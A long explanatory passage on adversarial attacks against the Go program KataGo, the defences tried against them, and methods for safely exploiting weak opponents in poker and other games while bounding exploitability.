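Wang and colleagues stopped the pass attack with one rule about when KataGo may pass. A simple rule can't stop the cyclic attack, because whether a ring of stones is in danger depends on the stones around it. The program has to learn to judge rings correctly. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on positions that contain rings, alternately training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds, and using a different type of neural network. The defended programs nearly always beat the original adversary, but each lost to new adversaries.

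### Why self-play leaves gaps

Self-play resembles fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the opponent's average play so far. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies provably approach an equilibrium. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player has faced rock once and paper three times. Against that record, scissors earns (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5 per round, paper earns 0.25 and rock loses 0.75, so the player chooses scissors. As scissors becomes more common in the record, rock becomes the best response, and each move's share eventually approaches one third.

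KataGo, however, trains against its current network rather than an average of all its predecessors. A rock-paper-scissors program that learned only to beat its latest version would cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back, and every version would have the maximum exploitability of 1.

KataGo's training also never computes an exact best response. A best response to KataGo would surround and capture its rings. But KataGo's training opponent uses the same network and also rates the rings as safe, so it rarely attacks them. In a comment on *Beyond the board*, a post that introduces the defence experiments, KataGo's developer David Wu explains that self-play covers ordinary fights between large groups fairly well but rarely produces rings. The network doesn't generalize well enough from those fights to rings.

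### Training on positions with rings

Wu has been adding the missing positions since December 2022. At first, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the original adversary's strategy. That share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other kinds of rings online. KataGo plays both sides from these positions, so its training games include captures of rings, and it learns from the results.

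This eventually worked against the original adversary, whose win rate fell to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then continued training that adversary against the defended network, and its win rate rose to 92%. They report that this extra training took 8% as much computation as the defence. They don't say how many visits KataGo had when the adversary won 92% of games, but when KataGo had 4,096 visits, the adversary won 65%.

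The table shows the results of attacks on successive KataGo networks. The last column gives all the computation that went into the adversary, including the earlier versions it started from, as a share of the computation that went into the network.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
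| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks on the December 2023 network to the training data. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits.

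Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned an older cyclic adversary against the May 2024 network for 293 days on a V100 graphics processor, 0.7% of the roughly 41,500 V100 days used to train the network. The new adversary makes KataGo form a larger, oblong ring. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training to save computation, so 56% probably understates what this attack could achieve at 65,536 visits.

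The May 2024 network had 4.7 times as much training on these positions as the May 2023 network, yet at 4,096 visits it lost more often to the adversary trained against it. The adversaries had different starting points and training schedules, so this doesn't show that the extra training made KataGo weaker against rings. But there is no sign that the defence was close to covering every kind of ring.

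### The gift attack

The gift attack relies on a rule called positional superko rather than on rings. The rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier whole-board position. KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two of its stones. Normally KataGo could then take one stone back, but the adversary has arranged the board so that this would repeat an earlier position. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary uses its next move to save a group of stones that should have been dead.

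In a game on *Positional adversarial training*, a page of the research team's website, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It offers two stones several times without harm. At move 344, the same offer brings a large dead group back to life. The same thing happens on the other side of the board at move 366, and KataGo loses the game.

KataGo's network receives a marker for every move that superko forbids, so it has the information it needs. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised. The same shape is fairly common in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes it harmless, and the exact version of the superko rule almost never matters.

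The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects misjudged rings. The adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo has more than 1,024 visits. At 512 visits the attack wins 91% of games, even though KataGo needs only 64 visits to play better than any human.

Older KataGo networks also misjudged positions from the gift attack when Wu tested them. KataGo had therefore been training against rings for about a year while a separate weakness went unreported. To encourage the adversary that found this weakness to look for something different, Tseng and colleagues started it from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack.

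### People against the defended networks

Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten the undefended programs, also learned these newer attacks from game records and played them without computer help. Their difficulty for him depended more on how much precision they required than on the adversary's win rate.

He beat the December 2023 network with the gift attack when it played without search, but failed several times when it searched with 256 and 512 visits. He could set up the shapes, but KataGo didn't offer the stones. Tseng and colleagues think the attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to find the gift but not enough to find what follows, and that a person can't control this as precisely as a program can.

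He needed more than 20 attempts to win with the cyclic attack against the same network at 512 visits. In the game he won, his last threat against the ring also threatened to cut off and capture a valuable group of stones at its end. KataGo let him take those stones and then played elsewhere instead of saving the ring. KataGo chooses the same losing move in the critical position even with 4,096 visits.

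The attack with the larger ring was much easier to copy. Pelrine used it to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. These are single wins by one expert who could study the adversary's games, so they don't establish a win rate. They show that people can still carry out cyclic attacks on a network that has been trained against these attacks for a year.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

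Wu's method depends on somebody noticing a new kind of ring and writing down positions. Tseng and colleagues automated this by repeatedly training an adversary to beat the program and then training the program to beat that adversary. They began with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary, and each round had two steps:

1. The KataGo network played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The self-play games were there to preserve its general strength.
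2. A new adversary, starting from the previous one, trained against a frozen copy of the improved network.

In every round, the network quickly learned to defend itself and won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It could also still beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But it rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play Go very badly apart from their one attack, and it kept losing to them when it used very little search.

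The network's nine training runs took 282 V100 days, about 1.3% of the compute used to train the original network. Training the adversaries took 5,114 V100 days, 18 times as much. On average, each round took 568 V100 days to find an attack and 31 to defend against it.

Tseng and colleagues tested the final network against the ninth adversary, which it had not trained against. They also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate networks. One leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture, and the other passes on its first few moves. The table includes the undefended 2022 network for comparison, with the same number of visits as its opponent.

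| Opponent of the final network | Final network's visits | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Adversary that leaves stones open to capture | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Adversary that leaves stones open to capture | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Adversary that passes at the start | 512 | 91% | 9% |
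| Adversary that passes at the start | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |
| Undefended 2022 network | 4,096 | 66% | 77% |

At 4,096 visits, the undefended network does better against the defended network than any of the adversaries do. It wins because it is slightly stronger at ordinary Go, as the extra training lowered the defended network's rating by about 107 Elo points. The adversaries are much weaker players, and they can win 59% or even 42% of games only because the defended network still makes bad mistakes. The 42% win rate does not by itself show that the defended network's exploitability is above zero, since a copy of the network would score 50%.

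The two separately trained adversaries show more clearly what the nine rounds achieved. Both win easily at 512 visits but almost never at 4,096, whereas the original adversary won 97% of its games against the undefended network at 4,096. Their progress stalled towards the end of training, which could mean that the defended network is hard to beat with more search or that these adversaries had settled on a poor version of the attack. The ninth adversary's results favour the second explanation, because that adversary also trained against no more than 512 visits and still won 42% of its games at 65,536.

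The adversary that leaves stones open to capture started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned about rings, but it still arrived at a cyclic attack. Even after the Go program had trained against rings for nine rounds, another weakness was no easier for this adversary to find than the cyclic one.

### Why a fix doesn't carry over

All nine adversaries in the series capture rings, but the rings vary in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them. A person who can defend against one version can almost certainly defend against all of them, and even an amateur could usually save the ring by capturing the group inside it first. The networks learned to handle particular rings without learning a defense that works against all of them.

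Wu points out that the ring can take many forms. It can have a large eye (an enclosed space that helps keep a group alive), a small eye or none. Its connections can be loose or solid. The group inside can be alive, dead or unsettled, and the ring's owner can be trying to make eyes, racing to capture an outside group, or both. Those four features give 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations, not counting differences in the ring's size or each group's liberties. An adversary that has found one form that works gains little by searching for others, so each round of training tends to reveal only one or two.

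At 568 V100 days per attack, finding one adversary for each of those 54 combinations would take about 31,000 V100 days, more than the 2022 network's entire training. This is a rough illustration, since some adversaries would cover several combinations and others would find nothing new. The amount of compute required explains why Tseng and colleagues see methods of finding attacks with less compute as one route to a better defence. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes defending against any fixed attack as "quick and easy".

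More search is an alternative to more training, but its benefit against adversaries is limited. Tseng and colleagues measured how many extra visits a network needs to beat a copy of itself whose visits stay fixed, and how many it needs to beat an adversary. None of the defended networks beat its strongest adversary with as few extra visits as it needed to beat its copy.

### A different kind of network

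Wu had suggested that KataGo misjudges rings because each layer of its convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points. If so, a network without that restriction might not have the problem. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, which divides the board into two-by-two squares of points and lets every square exchange information with every other in each layer.

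A 16-layer vision transformer learned Go through self-play, from scratch and without KataGo's games. Training took 563 V100 days. The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker for the same amount of computation per move. With 32,768 visits, its estimated rating was 3,863, just below the highest rating any human had reached (3,877). With 65,536 visits, the estimate was 3,974.

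The transformer also played against people. It played 1,000 ranked games on the KGS server and reached ninth place in a list dominated by programs. It won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other to Ryan Li, who chose a notoriously difficult opening that early KataGo networks had also misplayed. Wu had fixed this in KataGo by training it on positions from that opening, but the transformer had not trained on them. Li agreed to avoid the opening in the next game and lost.

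The original cyclic adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, the adversary won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits and found it the easiest of the defended programs to attack.

Fine-tuning the adversary against the transformer took 409 V100 days, about 73% of the compute used to train the transformer. The adversary's entire training history took more than four times as much compute as the transformer's training. But the transformer had little training by KataGo's standards, so the high percentage reflects its small compute budget more than its resistance to attack.

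One position shows that the transformer has the same problem with rings. On an 11×11 board, Black is winning because a white ring is in danger, but with 512 visits the transformer gives White a 79.9% chance of winning. If one stone is changed to break the ring, the transformer correctly lowers White's chance to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, it also evaluates the original position correctly.

So the convolutional design can't be the only cause, though it may contribute. The transformer became more vulnerable to the cyclic attack as training made it stronger, and so did a small convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues trained for comparison. They now suspect that the cause is self-play, or deep learning more generally, but they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

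*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer layers, and reports that it significantly reduces the success of the original cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues say the test used positions from that attack and that ResTNet was more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable. KataGo's training completely stopped the original attack but failed against the next one, so a test on positions from the original attack can't show how ResTNet would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

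### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's recent release notes don't report any new defence. The notes for version 1.16.0 (KataGo, 2025), published in April 2025, announce a new kind of training data and many bug fixes. Those for version 1.16.5, published in May 2026, announce experimental support for training transformers. Neither set of notes mentions rings or adversarial training. Wu may still be training on ring positions, because the notes describe the software, not the separate training run.

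In the summer of 2026, KataGo released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says in its announcement *Transformers are here* that they are significantly stronger and misread fewer complicated fights. The announcement doesn't mention a test against an adversary. The results for the earlier vision transformer are a reason not to assume that the new networks judge rings correctly, although the new networks are far stronger and may be designed differently.

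The most prominent recent human win against KataGo doesn't settle whether the weakness remains either. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a handicap of two extra stones. He had studied KataGo for months, and in the deciding game he concentrated on securing territory and avoided aggressive fighting. The handicap gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of that game. Even a perfect player in KataGo's position would presumably have lost to perfect play, so its losses are evidence about average-case strength and don't demonstrate exploitability. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

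### Other ways to train

Tseng and colleagues suggest several methods that might find and remove weaknesses such as the one the cyclic attack exploits during training. These methods replace the single opponent of ordinary self-play with a varied population of opponents, or change the learning rule to one designed to approach an equilibrium.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, in a league. The main programs play against themselves and against frozen copies of many earlier programs, so they don't forget how to beat old strategies. Other programs, called exploiters, train to find weaknesses in the main programs or in the league as a whole. Frozen copies of the exploiters then join the league, and the main programs must learn to beat them. Exploiters can start over from an earlier state, so they can find a different weakness instead of refining the last one.

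The nine-round defence was similar but had only one line of adversaries, each starting from its predecessor. A league would add the variety that defence seemed to lack, but it would also multiply the part of the training that takes the most compute.

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, choose the opponents more systematically. The method keeps a list of strategies and repeats three steps:

1. Play every strategy on the list against every other and record the average results.
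2. Compute an equilibrium of the small game in which each player picks a strategy from the list.
3. Train a best response to that equilibrium mixture and add it to the list.

In rock-paper-scissors, the list might start with only rock, to which the best response is paper. With rock and paper on the list, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the next best response is scissors. With all three on the list, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time, and no new strategy can improve on it. The method stops there, with an exploitability of zero, whereas a program trained only to beat its latest version would go back to rock.

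PSRO can stop too early if the training in the third step fails to find a best response that exists. In Go, this step is training an adversary, which is slow and sometimes fails, as it did with the two adversaries that stalled at 4,096 visits. The list might also need a great many strategies to cover every kind of ring.

DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash uses regularised learning instead. Ordinary learning can circle around an equilibrium without reaching it, so the method discourages large changes by comparing the current strategy with a fixed reference strategy. After each move, the player's reward becomes

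> reward − η × ln(current probability of the move / its probability in the reference strategy)

with the same correction in reverse for the opponent's moves, so that the game stays zero-sum. The number η sets the strength of the correction. If η is 0.2 and a player chooses rock half of the time when the reference is one third, every choice of rock costs 0.2 × ln(1.5) ≈ 0.08 points. With this correction the strategies settle down. The point where they settle becomes the new reference, and repeating the process leads towards an equilibrium of the original game. The proof is for an idealised version, and a neural network only approximates it.

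DeepNash also plays without a search like KataGo's, and Go programs depend heavily on search for their strength. Using DeepNash's method in Go would require combining it with search or accepting a much weaker player.

Another option is to let KataGo keep learning while an adversary trains against it, so that the adversary has to exploit a changing program. Libratus did something similar when it computed better replies every night of its match. This could protect a program whose owner controls it, but an attacker who has downloaded KataGo can freeze that copy and train against it.

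Tseng and colleagues propose these methods as future work but did not try any of them in Go, so their experiments can't show whether any would withstand a new adversary. The evidence from other large games is mixed. Sokota and colleagues report that most of the highest-ranked Stratego players who tried DeepNash at the 2023 world championship beat it. However, those players were not adversaries trained to exploit it, and DeepNash won most of its games there.

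No-limit hold'em is a more direct test. The competition programs that lost heavily to local best response approximated an equilibrium, but only of a simplified game that treated different hands as the same. A Go network that treats a ring of stones like any other group could fail in a similar way, whatever method its developers used to look for an equilibrium.

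## How much a safe strategy gives up against weak players

No adversary could beat an equilibrium strategy for Go or no-limit hold'em in the long run. Such a strategy would still win less than it could from players who make mistakes, because it doesn't adapt to them. How much less it wins depends on the game, the opponent's mistakes and which equilibrium strategy the player uses.

### A calling opponent in Kuhn poker

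Kuhn poker is small enough to work out by hand. Each player antes 1 chip and gets one card from a three-card deck of a jack, a queen and a king. Player 1 then checks or bets 1 chip. After a bet, player 2 calls or folds. After a check, player 2 either checks, which ends the betting, or bets 1 chip, after which player 1 calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The game value for player 1 is −1/18 chips per hand, because acting first is a disadvantage.

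In one equilibrium strategy, player 1 always bets the king, bluffs with the jack one time in three, and always checks the queen. If player 2 bets after a check, player 1 calls with the queen two times in three and folds the jack.

Suppose player 2 calls every bet and never bets. Player 1 then wins 2 chips with the king and breaks even with the queen, which meets a jack as often as a king. The jack loses 2 chips when player 1 bluffs and 1 chip otherwise, an average of 4/3. The equilibrium strategy therefore earns

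> (2 + 0 − 4/3) / 3 = 2/9 chips per hand

Bluffing is pointless against someone who never folds. If player 1 always checks the jack instead, it loses only 1 chip:

> (2 + 0 − 1) / 3 = 1/3 chips per hand

No strategy earns more against this opponent. But without the bluff, player 1 bets only with a king, so a better opponent would fold any other card. The table shows player 1's average result for each deal when the opponent plays a best response to the strategy without the bluff. This opponent folds the jack and queen to a bet, calls with the king, and bets only the king after a check.

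| Player 1's card | Player 2's card | With the bluff | Without the bluff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| King | Queen | +1 | +1 |
| King | Jack | +1 | +1 |
| Queen | King | −5/3 | −5/3 |
| Queen | Jack | +1 | +1 |
| Jack | King | −4/3 | −1 |
| Jack | Queen | −1/3 | −1 |
| Average | | −1/18 | −1/9 |

Dropping the bluff thus earns an extra 1/9 per hand from the calling opponent and lowers the guaranteed result by 1/18.

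Kuhn poker has other equilibrium strategies for player 1. One of them never bets first, always calls a bet with the king, and calls with the queen one time in three. It has the same guarantee of −1/18 but only breaks even against the calling opponent. A best response to this opponent earns 1/3, which is 7/18 more than the game value. The equilibrium strategy that bluffs earns 5/18 more than the game value, or 71% of the available gain, and the one that never bets first earns 1/18 more, or 14%. Two strategies with zero exploitability can therefore differ widely in how much they win from a weak player.

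### Leduc poker and Liar's Dice

Timbers and colleagues make the same kind of comparison for two somewhat larger games. In one, Leduc poker, a near-equilibrium strategy won 0.72 chips per game from their weak learned program, about 30% of what a best response would have won.

The other is Liar's Dice, in which players roll dice in secret and take turns making higher claims about all the dice until one challenges the other. There a near-equilibrium strategy won 0.655 per game from a program trained in the same way, which Timbers and colleagues put at 87% of the available winnings. (The exploitability in their table implies 83%.)

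The Leduc and Liar's Dice programs were both slightly more exploitable than random play, so the difference isn't simply that one was a bad player and the other wasn't. An equilibrium strategy profits when its opponent makes a losing move, such as calling a bet with the jack in Kuhn poker, but not when the opponent chooses among sound moves with the wrong frequencies. The Leduc program presumably made the second kind of error more often, but Timbers and colleagues did not break the losses down by type of error.

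### Best responses to the wrong opponent

To win as much as possible, a player needs a best response to the opponent's actual strategy, which it usually doesn't know. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling tested how a best response to one opponent performs against a different one in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007).

The researchers used seven programs for heads-up limit hold'em. Five approximated an equilibrium, and the other two, A60 and A80, were failed attempts at exploitative play. The researchers typically recorded five million hands played by a program, counted how often it took each action in a simplified version of the game, and computed a best response to those frequencies. They then played each response against all seven programs and against a newer near-equilibrium program, CFR5.

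The response to A60 won 2,170 mbb per hand from A60, which would have lost much less by folding every hand. The same response lost between 305 and 701 to each of the other programs. The responses to the other six programs all lost to A60, even though A60 is so weak. CFR5 beat all seven programs, but won only 93 from A60, about 4% of what the response designed for A60 won.

Even a small error in the model can substantially reduce winnings. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and the same simplified game, and differed only in how long the solver had run. The response computed for S1399 won 75 mbb per hand from S1239, while the response computed for S1239 itself won 106.

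### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise called restricted Nash response. It uses a modified game in which a coin toss before each hand, hidden from the player, decides whether the opponent has to follow the model (probability p) or can play freely (probability 1 − p). An equilibrium solver can handle this game like any other, and the player's side of the solution is the restricted Nash response.

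When the opponent is free, it plays a best response. If m is the model, the restricted Nash response is therefore the strategy s that maximises

> p × u(s, m) + (1 − p) × (v − exploitability of s)

The restricted Nash response is a best response to the model when p = 1 and an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p = 0. For any p above zero, no strategy wins more against the model without being more exploitable. If one did, it would have a higher value in the formula, which the restricted Nash response already maximises.

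In the Kuhn example, the restricted Nash response keeps the bluff if p is less than 1/3 and drops it if p is greater. At p = 1/3, the extra 1/9 won from the calling opponent in one third of hands exactly offsets the 1/18 lost in the other two thirds. Even a very small p is useful, because it selects the equilibrium strategy that earns 2/9 from this opponent instead of the one that earns nothing.

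Calculating restricted Nash responses for many values of p gives a curve of winnings against exploitability. A player can also compromise by choosing at random between a best response and an equilibrium strategy, but the results are often worse. In the rock-paper-scissors example with a population that favours rock, a mixture of this kind with an exploitability of 1/3 earns 1/12 per round. Playing paper two thirds of the time and rock one third has the same exploitability and earns 1/6. Always playing paper would earn 1/12 more per round, but would raise the exploitability from 1/3 to 1.

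The poker curves have a similar shape. Johanson and colleagues found that full best responses were exploitable for thousands of mbb per hand, and that giving up a small part of the winnings against the model removed most of this exploitability. The table compares full best responses with restricted ones with an exploitability of about 100. All results are in mbb per hand, and "elsewhere" means the worst result against any of the other programs.

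| Target | CFR5 against target | Full response against target | Full response elsewhere | Restricted response against target | Restricted response elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −701 | 582 | −45 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −557 | 293 | −29 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −231 | 85 | −23 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −109 | 112 | −24 |

Against A60, the restricted response won about a quarter as much as the full response, but six times as much as CFR5. The restricted response computed for S1399 won 105 against the nearly identical S1239, only 6 less than the one computed for S1239.

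The limit of 100 applies only to the simplified game. These strategies may be much more exploitable in the real game, since even the least exploitable of the 2010 competition programs that Johanson's later group measured could lose 135.

Johanson and colleagues also tested programs that could switch between four responses during matches of 1,000 hands, favouring whichever had done best so far. They had not used two of the opponents, BluffBot and Monash, to compute the responses. The program that used restricted responses won more from these two than CFR5 did, and the one that used full best responses did poorly.

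Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, think it is too pessimistic to assume that an opponent who departs from the model will play a perfect counter-strategy. An opponent's real strategy may just be slightly different from the model, and they prove that a small enough difference has only a small effect on the result. Their bound allows an error in each probability of

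> acceptable loss / (largest payoff × number of strategies open to the opponent)

This is reassuring in a game with few moves, but poker has so many complete strategies that the bound allows almost no error. The 30% loss between S1239 and S1399 also suggests that similar programs can differ enough to affect a best response. Ganzfried and Sun list several ways a model can be badly wrong. For instance, an opponent might play cautiously at first and become aggressive once the other player starts to exploit the caution.

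*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) compares how much a player misses when its belief about the opponent is right with how much it risks when the belief is wrong. The paper uses matching pennies to show that some loss of safety is unavoidable. In this game, each player shows heads or tails, and the first player wins 1 if they match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose the first player believes the other will always show heads, and so shows heads with probability x ≥ 1/2. On average, this earns 2x − 1 if the belief is right and can lose 2x − 1 if it is wrong, so every gain in winnings adds the same amount to exploitability. In Kuhn poker, by contrast, dropping the bluff gains twice as much as it risks.

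### Risking only what the opponent has already given away

A player using a restricted Nash response takes a fixed risk on every hand. Over a longer match, a player can instead adjust its risk based on what has happened so far. Ganzfried (2022) notes in *Safe Equilibrium* that this can guarantee at least the game value over the whole match.

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, introduced algorithms with this guarantee. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain how they work and recall that Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that no such algorithm could exist. It relies on what they call gifts, which are mistakes that cost the opponent something even against an equilibrium strategy. The player keeps a running allowance that starts at zero:

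1. If the allowance is at least as large as the exploitability of the best response to its current model of the opponent, the player uses that best response. Otherwise it uses an equilibrium strategy.
2. After the hand, the player looks at what the opponent did and with which cards. It assumes that the opponent would have played perfectly in every situation it didn't observe.
3. The player works out its expected result against that opponent, subtracts the game value, and adds the difference to the allowance.

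Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker starts with the equilibrium strategy that includes bluffing. Player 1 bets with a king, and player 2 calls with the jack. This call costs player 2 an extra chip in one of the six possible deals, so the allowance rises to 1/6. Player 1's exploitability without the bluff is 1/18, so player 1 can stop bluffing for three hands. The allowance falls by 1/18 in each hand unless player 2 makes another mistake. If player 2 makes none, the allowance reaches zero after the third hand and player 1 starts bluffing again.

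The allowance can't simply be the chips the player has won, because winnings from luck average out to zero. A player who took risks after every lucky hand could end up below the game value on average.

Some opponents never give gifts, however badly they play. In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy breaks even against the only equilibrium strategy, so even always playing rock loses nothing on average and isn't a gift. Ganzfried and Sun give the example of an opponent who has played rock a thousand times in a row. They think playing paper more often would be desirable, but it would break the safety guarantee. The opponent might switch to scissors on the next round, and then the player would be below the game value with no earlier gift to make up for it.

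Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for large poker games. Jeary and Turrini replace the game value with the worst-case result of the player's starting strategy, so their version guarantees only that exploiting the opponent won't make that result worse. This is a weak guarantee for a program whose worst case is already bad. Slumbot, for example, lost 4,020 mbb per hand to local best response, so the guarantee would still allow it to lose at least that much. The player also has to know the starting strategy's worst-case result, which nobody can compute exactly in no-limit hold'em.

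### Checking the risk before playing

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, combine restricted responses with an exact check. Their program sets a budget, such as 0.15 chips per hand in Leduc poker, and never plays a strategy whose exploitability exceeds it. The program starts with an equilibrium strategy and stops to reconsider at set points in the match:

1. It groups similar situations and calculates a confidence interval for how often the opponent takes each action in each group.
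2. It treats an action as a mistake only if the whole interval lies well away from the equilibrium frequency, and then assumes the smallest deviation consistent with the interval.
3. It computes restricted responses to this cautious model for several values of p.
4. It calculates a best response to each candidate, and plays only candidates whose exploitability is within the budget.

If the model of the opponent is wrong, the program may win less than it could have, but its worst-case loss stays within the budget because the check doesn't use the model. This is a weaker guarantee than Ganzfried and Sandholm's, since a perfect opponent could win up to the budget on every hand.

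Li and Huang tested the method in 800-hand matches against 24 artificial opponents, half with one or two glaring mistakes and half with small deviations throughout. The table compares it with other methods, including one that waits for solid evidence of a mistake and then switches to a full best response. It shows gains in chips per hand above the game value over the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Average gain | Highest exploitability of any strategy played |
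| --- | --- | --- |
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Full best response to the model in half of hands | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Certified restricted response | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Wait for evidence, then full best response | 0.034 | Not certified |

Li and Huang emphasise that their method gained 6.2 times as much as waiting for evidence, but that is a weak baseline. A restricted response with a fixed p did almost as well and happened to stay within the budget. The check mainly guarantees that the program will stay within it. Against an opponent that kept recalculating its best response, the certified program never lost more than about 0.063 chips per hand on average, while a version without the budget lost 1.79.

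The certified program won only 18% of what a player who knew each opponent's strategy would have won. One reason is that small deviations take many hands to confirm. If an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, the program needs about 1,000 observations to confirm the difference, but 800 hands provide only tens of observations for each group of situations. The program tried to exploit one of the 12 opponents with small deviations within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000.

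Large mistakes can also be hard to detect if they come up rarely. In a bigger version of Leduc poker, Li and Huang tested three opponents that a best response would beat by at least 1.3 chips per hand. The certified program won nothing extra from any of them in 800 hands, because it encountered too few of the situations where they made mistakes.

The check takes about 3 milliseconds in Leduc poker, while computing each candidate takes almost 7 seconds. But the check requires an exact best response, so it doesn't extend to no-limit hold'em or Go.

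### Learning to recognise weak opponents

Other recent programs learn from experience how to adapt to their opponents. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) extend the poker program AlphaHoldem so that it can use the hands it has already played against an opponent to exploit that opponent's mistakes.

StratFormer, the program by Caen and colleagues, also tracks how often its opponent folds, calls and raises. In the first of two training phases, it plays an equilibrium strategy while learning to predict its opponents' actions. In the second, it learns to move towards a best response. The training pulls it back towards equilibrium when the opponent is itself close to equilibrium, but not at all when the opponent's exploitability is 0.40 big blinds per hand or more.

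In Leduc poker, StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium strategy did against the same 12 test opponents. Almost two thirds of the total gain came from one opponent, a reckless raiser against which StratFormer won an extra 0.821 big blinds per hand. Without that opponent, the average gain is about 0.04.

StratFormer did worse than the equilibrium strategy against four of the 12 opponents. It did worst against one that calls slightly too often, earning 0.171 less per hand. Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffed too much against players who rarely fold, the mistake illustrated by the Kuhn example. A program can apparently learn to predict an opponent well without learning to exploit it.

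Caen and colleagues say StratFormer maintains "near-equilibrium safety" because it did only 0.050 worse against an equilibrium opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. That result gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and an opponent that set out to exploit StratFormer's adaptation might win far more. The earlier poker experiments give some reason to expect this, since training that rewards full best responses tends to produce strategies that lose heavily to some opponents.

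### Scoring rules

A competition's scoring rule affects whether exploiting weak players improves a program's ranking. The Annual Computer Poker Competition used two rules. One ranked programs by their total winnings against all the other entrants. Under the other, the organisers repeatedly removed the program with the lowest winnings and recalculated the results without it.

The results of Johanson and colleagues show how these rules can disagree. Imagine a competition between A60, the restricted response to A60, and CFR5. The restricted response won 582 mbb per hand from A60 and lost 45 to CFR5, and CFR5 won 93 from A60. Their average results would be

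| Program | Average against the other two |
| --- | --- |
| Restricted response to A60 | +268.5 |
| CFR5 | +69 |
| A60 | −337.5 |

The restricted response wins by total winnings. Under elimination, A60 goes out first, and then CFR5 beats the restricted response by 45. The same results produce different winners because ranking by total winnings rewards winning a lot from a weak player, while elimination rewards beating the strongest rival.

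This happened in the 2010 limit hold'em competition, where Hyperborean was the least exploitable of the programs measured but won neither event. PULPO won the event scored by total winnings, and Rockhopper won the one scored by elimination. Neither scoring rule measures the worst case. Elimination removes the weak players, but the survivors are not necessarily trying to exploit one another.

The repeated rock-paper-scissors benchmark by Lanctot and colleagues instead reports average winnings and worst loss side by side, which shows how the two can conflict. PhasenBott has higher average winnings than Biopic, but subtracting each program's worst loss from its average puts Biopic ahead, 159 to 120.

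The benchmark also shows how much a player can gain by going beyond what safe exploitation allows. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy would average zero against the pool and no opponent gives a gift, yet Greenberg averaged 288 points per game and lost almost nothing to its worst opponent in the pool. But an opponent with a copy of Greenberg could use it to anticipate Greenberg's moves, and would probably win far more than that opponent did unless Greenberg chose almost at random.

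## Which meaning should a superhuman claim rest on?

People who disagree about whether KataGo is superhuman mostly agree about how it plays. It would beat any professional who didn't know about the cyclic attack, but a strong amateur who has studied the attack can beat it. They disagree about which of these facts should decide whether KataGo counts as superhuman.

### Average results against the best humans

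Most papers call a program superhuman because of its average results. Straka and colleagues rely on a public ladder, and Sokota and colleagues on a match against one champion. Kong and colleagues use a looser definition, which a program could meet by beating other strong programs without playing a person.

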